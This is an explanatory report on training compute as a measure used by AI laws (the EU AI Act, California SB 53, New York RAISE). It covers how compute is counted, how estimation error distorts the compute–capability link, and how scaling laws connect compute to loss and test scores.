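# Training compute as a predictor of AI capability and risk

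## What training compute is and what it is asked to predict

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models, the total exceeds 10^25, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government, California and New York have all included training compute thresholds in their rules on AI. The developer of a model that exceeds a threshold takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a public authority.

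Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a proxy for what the model can do and, less directly, what harm it could cause, because both are hard to measure. Critics say compute has become too weak a predictor, because newer models often outperform older ones trained with far more of it. Defenders reply that the most capable models still come from the developers who use the most compute, so it still identifies the leaders even if a fixed threshold misses some models. The two sides are often answering different questions, since critics are asking whether compute predicts a model's capability and defenders are asking whether it identifies the leading developers.

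### Operations, parameters and stages of training

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training means finding good values for the parameters. A computer feeds the model data, compares the model's output with the right answer, and nudges every parameter to make the next output slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all the work is multiplying and adding numbers stored in a format called floating point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

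People often confuse FLOP, the total number of operations, with FLOP/s, the number a chip performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defence of compute-based rules from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a processor designed for AI work that can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 A100s running at full speed for a year.

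In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. The pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen before. A pretrained model has a great deal of general knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts questions or tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Published compute figures usually cover pretraining alone, though several of the laws also count the later stages.

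### The rule C = 6ND

For pretraining there is a simple way to estimate the total. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training, then training compute C is roughly

C = 6ND

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The computer then works backward from the error to find out how to correct it. This takes about 4 operations per parameter, twice as many, because the computer has to calculate both how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next.

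Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It released two smaller models at the same time, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained each on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model and 7.2 × 10^23 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Only the largest of the three models is above the European threshold of 10^25, and all three are below the American threshold of 10^26.

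A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the data gets a different model with the same C. The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the data or the training method. It is an approximation, too. Some models, for instance, use only part of their parameters for each token, so N must count only that part.

According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it takes roughly twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the European and American thresholds.

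### The laws that use the number

The first compute threshold to take effect was in the US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to notify the government when they were developing or planning such a model, describe how they protected its weights (its parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters, based on their speed in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. As of September 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

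The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one fit for a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission that the model has crossed this threshold, but can try to persuade the Commission that it poses no such risk despite its compute. Unless the developer succeeds, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

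The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). A 2026 amending regulation postponed the Act's provisions on "high-risk" AI systems. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

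In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and RL. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a transparency report on it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their own models in-house.

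New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature rewrote it in 2026, and the new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definition of a frontier model and its revenue test. Some of its rules are stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A large developer that breaks the main rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the state opened registration and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit.

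These four measures impose disclosure, testing and reporting requirements on models trained above the compute threshold, but none forbids training them. Two pending proposals may change that. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which two New York legislators introduced in October 2026, would let a state office limit the computing resources that developers use for training when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The state would then control compute itself, which present laws use as an indicator of something else. The bill would also cover developers based on spending, if they have spent over $1 billion on frontier models in three years, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed in November to add emergency shutdown powers and mandatory outside oversight to the state's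 rules (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler give six reasons for using compute to decide which models deserve attention. The most important is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and therefore riskier. As training compute grows, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way, described by formulas called scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. More people will also depend on it, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler concede that this is perhaps the most controversial of their reasons, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker had already criticized it in 2024.

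Several of the other reasons are practical. Compute is a single figure that a developer can easily calculate from the design of the model or from records of chip use. Both N and D are part of the plan for a training run, so a developer can estimate C before the run begins, whereas the model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. An early estimate matters for precautions such as security against theft, which do little good after a theft has happened. Outsiders can also check compute, because the companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model.

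Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. If a law applied to models that score above some mark on a particular test, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on that test while leaving it just as useful for everything else. To get under a compute threshold, the developer would have to use less compute and, with the same methods, accept a weaker model. Better methods do allow the same capability from less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress, not evasion. That distinction is fair as a judgment of the developer's motives, but it helps the regulator less, because a capable model falls below the threshold either way.

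The last reason is that a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and one of 10^26 about $70 million. Those figures exclude salaries and experiments before the final run, and they call their assumed rental price optimistic. Few start-ups or universities could pay such sums. But this protection weakens over time, because the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips has been doubling about every two years. California and New York also use a revenue test, which exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties regardless of how much compute they use.

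California has since written similar considerations into law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Any measure that replaces compute will have to do well on the same points. Test scores do badly on the first, as does the number of users, which nobody knows before release.

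These practical merits would matter little if compute did not track capability. A developer can also measure the electricity its offices use, estimate it in advance and have the utility company confirm it, but nobody would regulate AI models by that number. The argument about gaming also depends on the link, since cutting compute is a sacrifice only if it makes the model worse. Heim and Koessler accept that the link is rough, so they use the compute threshold only as an initial filter to select models for a closer look. What the developer must do next depends on tests of the model itself. They compare this threshold to the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The user count identifies platforms where any harm would be widespread, without showing that they are harmful.

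### Four questions

How good does the link have to be, and between what and what? Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. None of the three correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The chain is a useful start, but much of the dispute turns on something it leaves open, namely which models one is comparing. "Compute predicts capability" can be true of one comparison and false of another. Four questions need separate answers:

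1. With the method unchanged, does more compute give a better model?
2. Across models from different makers and years, does compute indicate capability?
3. Are the most capable models those trained with the most compute?
4. Does compute indicate danger?

Question 1 concerns a single developer that changes only the scale of its models and keeps the architecture, the kind of data and the training procedure the same, much as happened across the three Llama 3.1 models. Scaling laws describe this situation. The answer matters to a company deciding whether to buy more chips, but it is less useful to a regulator, because the models a regulator reviews differ in many ways besides compute.

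A fixed threshold raises question 2. A statute that sets a threshold of 10^26 applies the same figure to every model, regardless of developer or year. But algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods and data improve, which can weaken the link between compute and capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that rate held, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model with a sixteenth of the compute.

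Question 3 is only about the top of the field on a given date. California's legislature was concerned with this when it wrote that the state needed laws to "track the frontier" without burdening smaller companies behind it. The answer can be yes even if compute is a poor predictor for models in general, because the same few companies may have both the best methods and the most chips. It can also be no when the general correlation is strong, because a close fit across hundreds of models can still put the top three in the wrong order.

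Question 4 involves factors outside the model. According to Heim and Koessler, risk also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, on how many people are both willing and able to misuse it, and on how well society copes with attacks and failures. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also become this dangerous in future and may then need further legislation.

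A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. In 2023 a laboratory trains two models by the same method, one with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and one with 3 × 10^25, and the larger run produces the better model. By 2026 methods have improved, and a start-up uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that beats both. That same year a large company uses the new methods and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train the best model in the world. The company keeps its model on its own servers, where it can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who make them. The start-up puts its model online for anyone to download and alter, and the model is capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack.

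The answer to question 1 is yes for the laboratory's two models. The answer to question 2 is no for the start-up's model, which beats a rival trained with six times the compute. The answer to question 3 is yes for the large company's model. The answer to question 4 is no, at least for this pair, because the start-up's model is the more dangerous of the two 2026 models despite using a fortieth of the compute. A critic of compute thresholds could accurately cite the start-up, and a defender could accurately cite the large company. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the large company's model and the laboratory's outdated one, but not the start-up's.

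## Counting a model's training compute

To answer any of the four questions, a researcher needs a compute figure for every model in the comparison. A developer with good records should get nearly the same figure whether it calculates from the model's design or from the chip time used in training. Larger differences arise because people disagree about which computation to count toward a model, and because outsiders have to guess at numbers that developers keep secret.

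### Two ways to count

The rule C = 6ND gives a count from the number of parameters and tokens. The other method starts from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how that research institute fills in its public database of AI models.

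One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

At 30% utilisation, the estimate would be 4.0 × 10^23. Developers often don't report utilisation, so Epoch AI prefers to count from the model's design when it knows enough about the model.

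Counting from the design can overstate training compute when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts architecture, which contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. Putting the full parameter count into 6ND would overstate its compute by a factor of about 32.

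The count also depends on smaller conventions. A chip often does a multiplication and an addition in one step, which some sources report as one operation and Epoch AI counts as two. Chips also run faster on less precise numbers, but both Epoch AI and the Commission count operations the same way at any precision.

### Pretraining alone, or the later stages too

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only pretraining compute. They point out that researchers fitted the scaling laws to pretraining compute, so there was no comparable evidence linking capability to a total that also includes later stages such as fine-tuning. They also consider a combined total impractical, because many companies may repeatedly fine-tune the same pretrained model, and each would have to recalculate the total. In 2024, the later stages also added little to the total. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as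 much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model at 200%.

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage in the law, counts computation "across the activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities" of a model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data written by an AI model). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a more complicated rule in California's vetoed SB 1047. Fine-tuning a model already covered by the bill with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have made it a separate covered model.

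Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. Testing the finished model, as they propose, lets a regulator account for these improvements. But a researcher who wants to know whether compute predicts capability would still be comparing the compute of the pretrained model with the abilities of the finished one.

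### How large RL has become

The 1% figure dates from before developers began using RL on a large scale to teach models to reason. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article from a chip and AI research firm, reported in June 2025 that laboratories generally used little compute for RL compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' later *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, eighteen months of progress at OpenAI came from the later stages of training. That is good evidence that RL matters, but RL could have produced much of the gain with a small share of the compute.

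The coding-software company Cursor has published a much higher share for its 2026 model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot. The 85% may include further pretraining as well as RL, since Cursor gave the previous version of Composer both. Cursor also started from a model that another company had pretrained, so its ratio is weak evidence about laboratories that pretrain their own.

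Two papers examine what share of training compute should go to RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of a fixed budget by stopping pretraining at different points and spending the rest on RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives the best split in a simplified mathematical setting, where pretraining gets the largest share and RL's share first rises with the budget, then falls. The rising share in the experiment therefore can't simply be extrapolated to models thousands of times larger.

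Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the data on RL scaling thin. The old figure of 1% is no longer a safe assumption for a leading model, but there is no good public figure to replace it.

RL compute is also harder to count. The 6 in 6ND covers one prediction and one correction for each token. In RL, the model writes its attempts, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from some or all of them. If it writes four attempts of equal length and learns from one, each token it learns from takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter, plus the compute for scoring. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring, and suggests that papers report this division along with the total.

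Spending and chip time are also poor guides to RL's share of training compute, because utilisation is lower while a model is generating text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For RL, it gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If a laboratory divided its chip time equally between the two stages, with utilisation of 30% in pretraining and 10% in RL, RL would account for only a quarter of the FLOP.

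### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines expand on Recital 111. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

The count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100. The exception is synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Developers can also leave out safety testing, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, and calculations that chips repeat to save memory. They don't have to count the compute used to train a reward model, which scores attempts during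 RL. The compute used to run one appears to count under the general rule, though the guidelines don't mention it.

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and its developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model. A developer that starts from another model's weights must count that model's training compute. The rule for distillation is lenient, since both methods pass on abilities that the other model's training compute produced. The reason may be practical, because a developer that buys access to a rival's model usually can't find out how much compute went into it.

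A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A developer builds a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters, of which 60 billion are active for each token, and pretrains it on 20 trillion tokens. RL takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the training data is 2 trillion tokens generated by a larger model with 400 billion active parameters. At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, generating this data adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

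| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining and RL | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining, RL and writing the synthetic data | 1.18 × 10^25 |
| All of these and the training of the larger model | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining, using all 600 billion parameters by mistake | 7.2 × 10^25 |

Heim and Koessler's method gives the first figure, which is below the European threshold of 10^25, while the Commission's gives the third, which is above it. Heim and Koessler consider the exact details of measurement unimportant because compute in the largest runs grows so quickly. If that compute grows fourfold a year, the difference between these two figures equals about four months of growth. That matters little to a regulator following the frontier, but for a developer whose model is close to the threshold, the choice of method can determine whether the model exceeds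 it.

The guidelines also allow a developer's estimate to be off by up to 30%, because the developer may have to report before training is complete. A model with a reported total of 8 × 10^24 could therefore have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25. Developers must document their assumptions and uncertainty.

A company that modifies another developer's model counts as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. On the reading of Cursor's figure given above, Composer 2.5 would far exceed that limit.

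These totals leave out most of the computing that AI companies do to develop their models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released accounted for 9.6% of this. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose figures became public when they listed on the stock market. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, other research and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. The final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

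Leaving experiments out of a model's training compute makes sense if the question is what a given run produces. But when a company copies methods that a rival discovered through extensive experiments, the compute used for those experiments appears in neither company's total.

### Estimates from outside

When a developer publishes a model's total training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, it calculates the total from the model's design or the training hardware, filling gaps with assumptions drawn from comparable models. For the most secretive developers, it sometimes estimates compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the secret model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study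 the relationship between compute and benchmark scores, since the estimates are themselves derived from that relationship.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how uncertain they are. It is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 for a "Confident" estimate, 10 for a "Likely" one and 31 for a "Speculative" one. An estimate for a language model is still Confident if Epoch has to guess the utilisation, but other missing details add more uncertainty. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week of training on one chip but not the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of 4. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is Speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training. A Speculative estimate of 10^25 has a 90% range of roughly 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the American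 threshold.

Many models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had one. It also counts a pretrained model and its later versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count once. The main compute field in the database covers pretraining, and a separate column covers fine-tuning. If SemiAnalysis is right about OpenAI, o1, o3 and GPT-5 share one pretraining figure despite their different abilities. A test using that figure would attribute none of the progress between them to compute, even though RL compute produced some of it.

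### What error does to a test

Suppose a researcher plots models' scores on a capability test against the logarithm of their training compute and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. Random errors in the compute figures make this slope too shallow. Some models appear at the high end only because someone overestimated their compute, and they score lower than models that really used that much. Models with underestimated compute similarly raise the average score at the low end.

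To see by how much, let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's true compute, and let its score be

y = a + bx + e

where b is the true slope and e is the effect of everything else. The researcher has only an estimate, w = x + u, where u is the error. Assume that the errors average zero and are unrelated to both x and e. The standard method of fitting a line, least squares, gives a slope equal to the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The covariance is b × Var(x), because the errors have nothing to do with the scores. The variance of w is Var(x) + Var(u). So with a large sample,

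fitted slope = b × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

If estimates are typically off by a factor of 3, taken here as one standard deviation, u has a standard deviation of log10(3) = 0.477 and a variance of 0.228. If the models' true compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the variance of x is 2.25, and the fitted slope is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.228), or about 91%, of the true slope. If true compute has a standard deviation of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, the variance of x is 0.09, and the fitted slope is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.228), or about 28%, of the true slope.

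The next table repeats the calculation for Epoch AI's three grades. It assumes that the errors in the logarithm follow a bell curve, so a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. The percentages illustrate the formula and do not come from a real set of models.

| Error in the compute estimates | Slope kept, spread of 1.5 | Slope kept, spread of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (90% within a factor of 3) | 96% | 52% |
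| Typical error of a factor of 3 | 91% | 28% |
| Likely (90% within a factor of 10) | 86% | 20% |
| Speculative (90% within a factor of 31) | 73% | 10% |

With a spread of 1.5, about two-thirds of the models are within a factor of 32 of the average, as they might be in a sample running from university projects to the largest commercial models. Even poor estimates of compute would show a clear link between compute and capability in such a sample. With a spread of 0.3, two-thirds are within a factor of 2, as they might be in a comparison of rival models near the frontier. Finding almost no link among those models may mostly reflect error in the estimates, but it doesn't show that the true link is strong, since a weak one would give much the same result.

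Adding more models does not help, because the fitted slope converges to the wrong value. A researcher who knows how large the errors are can correct the slope by dividing it by the fraction in the table, but with a fraction of 28%, this also multiplies the slope's uncertainty by about 3.5. More accurate compute figures would help more. A consistent definition of training compute would too, because mixing pretraining-only totals with full totals adds another error. In the invented example above, the two totals differ by a factor of 1.6, or 0.21 orders of magnitude, which is large compared with a spread of 0.3.

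Errors that aren't random can affect the results differently. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the line shifts sideways but keeps its slope. If people overestimate mainly the strongest models, perhaps because they assume a very capable model must have used a lot of compute, the link between compute and capability can look stronger than it is. This may be happening with at least one leading developer, since Anthropic says outsiders generally overestimate its training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

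## From compute to prediction error to test scores

If a developer pretrains a model with more compute and keeps its method the same, the model predicts text better, and the developer can forecast roughly how much better. Models that predict text better also tend to score higher on tests. So the answer to question 1 is yes, at least for pretraining and for average scores. The link is much weaker for any single ability, and it fails when two models differ in their reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's scores a lot without changing its pretraining loss.

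### From compute to loss

To measure pretraining loss, a researcher takes text the model has not seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is 1.15. Researchers also call this cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. It can't reach zero on real text, because the next word isn't always predictable.

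Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of compute:

L = (K / C)^0.050

Here K is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and the formula assumes that the developer picks the best model size for its compute. Multiplying compute by ten divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, so the loss falls by about 11%. The formula can't hold indefinitely as compute grows, because it lets the loss get arbitrarily close to zero.

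Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. For a given amount of compute, a larger model means fewer tokens, because C = 6ND, so one term falls as the other rises. The loss is lowest when N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. With that split, the formula becomes approximately

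L = 1.69 + 1,070 / C^0.1535

Each tenfold increase in compute now removes 30% of the loss above the floor. The total falls by less each time:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.139 | |
| 10^23 | 2.005 | 0.134 |
| 10^24 | 1.911 | 0.094 |
| 10^25 | 1.845 | 0.066 |
| 10^26 | 1.799 | 0.046 |

Going from the European threshold to the American one lowers the predicted loss by only 2.5%. The last rows extend the formula well beyond the runs it was fitted to, where the choice of constants matters. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from a plot in Hoffmann's paper and found a floor of 1.82 and steeper exponents. With those constants, the last fall in loss in the table is 0.032 instead of 0.046.

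For Meta's three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Hoffmann's formula gives losses of 1.95, 1.86 and 1.82. Meta used different data from Hoffmann's, so its real losses will differ, but they should still fall as compute rises. Meta trained the smallest model on 15 trillion tokens. According to the formula, a larger model trained on fewer tokens would have reached 1.92 with the same compute, but it would have cost more to run.

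These constants hold only for one training method and one kind of data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much the method matters by training small models with the public datasets and published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in model design had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. They compared the models by test scores because prediction error on a single text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. They also suspect that better data helps large models less. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to predict what more compute will do for its present method, but the next method will have a different curve.

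### From loss to test scores

A 2.5% fall in loss may matter more than its size suggests, because the loss is an average over every token. Many tokens are easy, such as the end of a common phrase, and a test may depend on the few hard ones, such as the result of a calculation.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the loss of about thirty openly available models with their average scores on twelve benchmarks. It measured loss as the number of bits each model needed per character to compress text. Better prediction means fewer bits, because a program can give shorter codes to the tokens a model expects. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, and the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of three areas: knowledge, coding and mathematics. The models came from many developers, which suggests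 that loss captures improvements in method as well as in compute. But these were pretrained models, from before large-scale RL.

Scores on a single test are harder to forecast than an average over twelve. Many multiple-choice tests count the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.15, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the score on the question drops from 1 to 0. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to know how scale changes the probability of each wrong answer, which the loss on correct text doesn't show. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but it doesn't help if larger models systematically assign more probability to the same wrong answers.

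Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast for ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Meta first used small training runs to predict, from compute, its largest model's loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into the share of questions answered correctly, adding its older Llama 2 models as data points. The forecast extended over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly lower than the model's actual score.

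The second step, from prediction error to test scores, requires models that already do better than chance on the test. When every existing model fails at a task, there is no curve to fit. This is usually the case for the dangerous abilities that regulators most want to foresee.

Scores are even harder to predict on tasks with many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^20. The model succeeds about 1% of the time when p is 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. The ability seems to appear quite suddenly, even though the model improves steadily at each step. A developer who knew p and the number of steps could predict this, but nobody knows either number for a task like planning a cyberattack.

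People made the same complaint when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A comment in the forum thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* objects that you can't tell from prediction error alone that a model scoring 0.80 bits per character on a standard text will be useful when one scoring 0.90 is largely useless. Prediction error had kept falling as expected, but GPT-3's abilities still surprised people.

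### OpenAI's loss figures

Until recently, outsiders could study these relationships only in small or openly available models. In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki considers loss the best single measure of AI progress and wants developers to base shared safety limits on it.

OpenAI measured 13 models after pretraining, using a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Newer models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are averages per token, the geometric mean of the probability each model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to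 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. These figures can't be compared with Hoffmann's, because code and ordinary prose are not equally predictable.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but the forecast does not specify what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

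Loss has recently started falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the rate after the break at four to ten times the earlier rate, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

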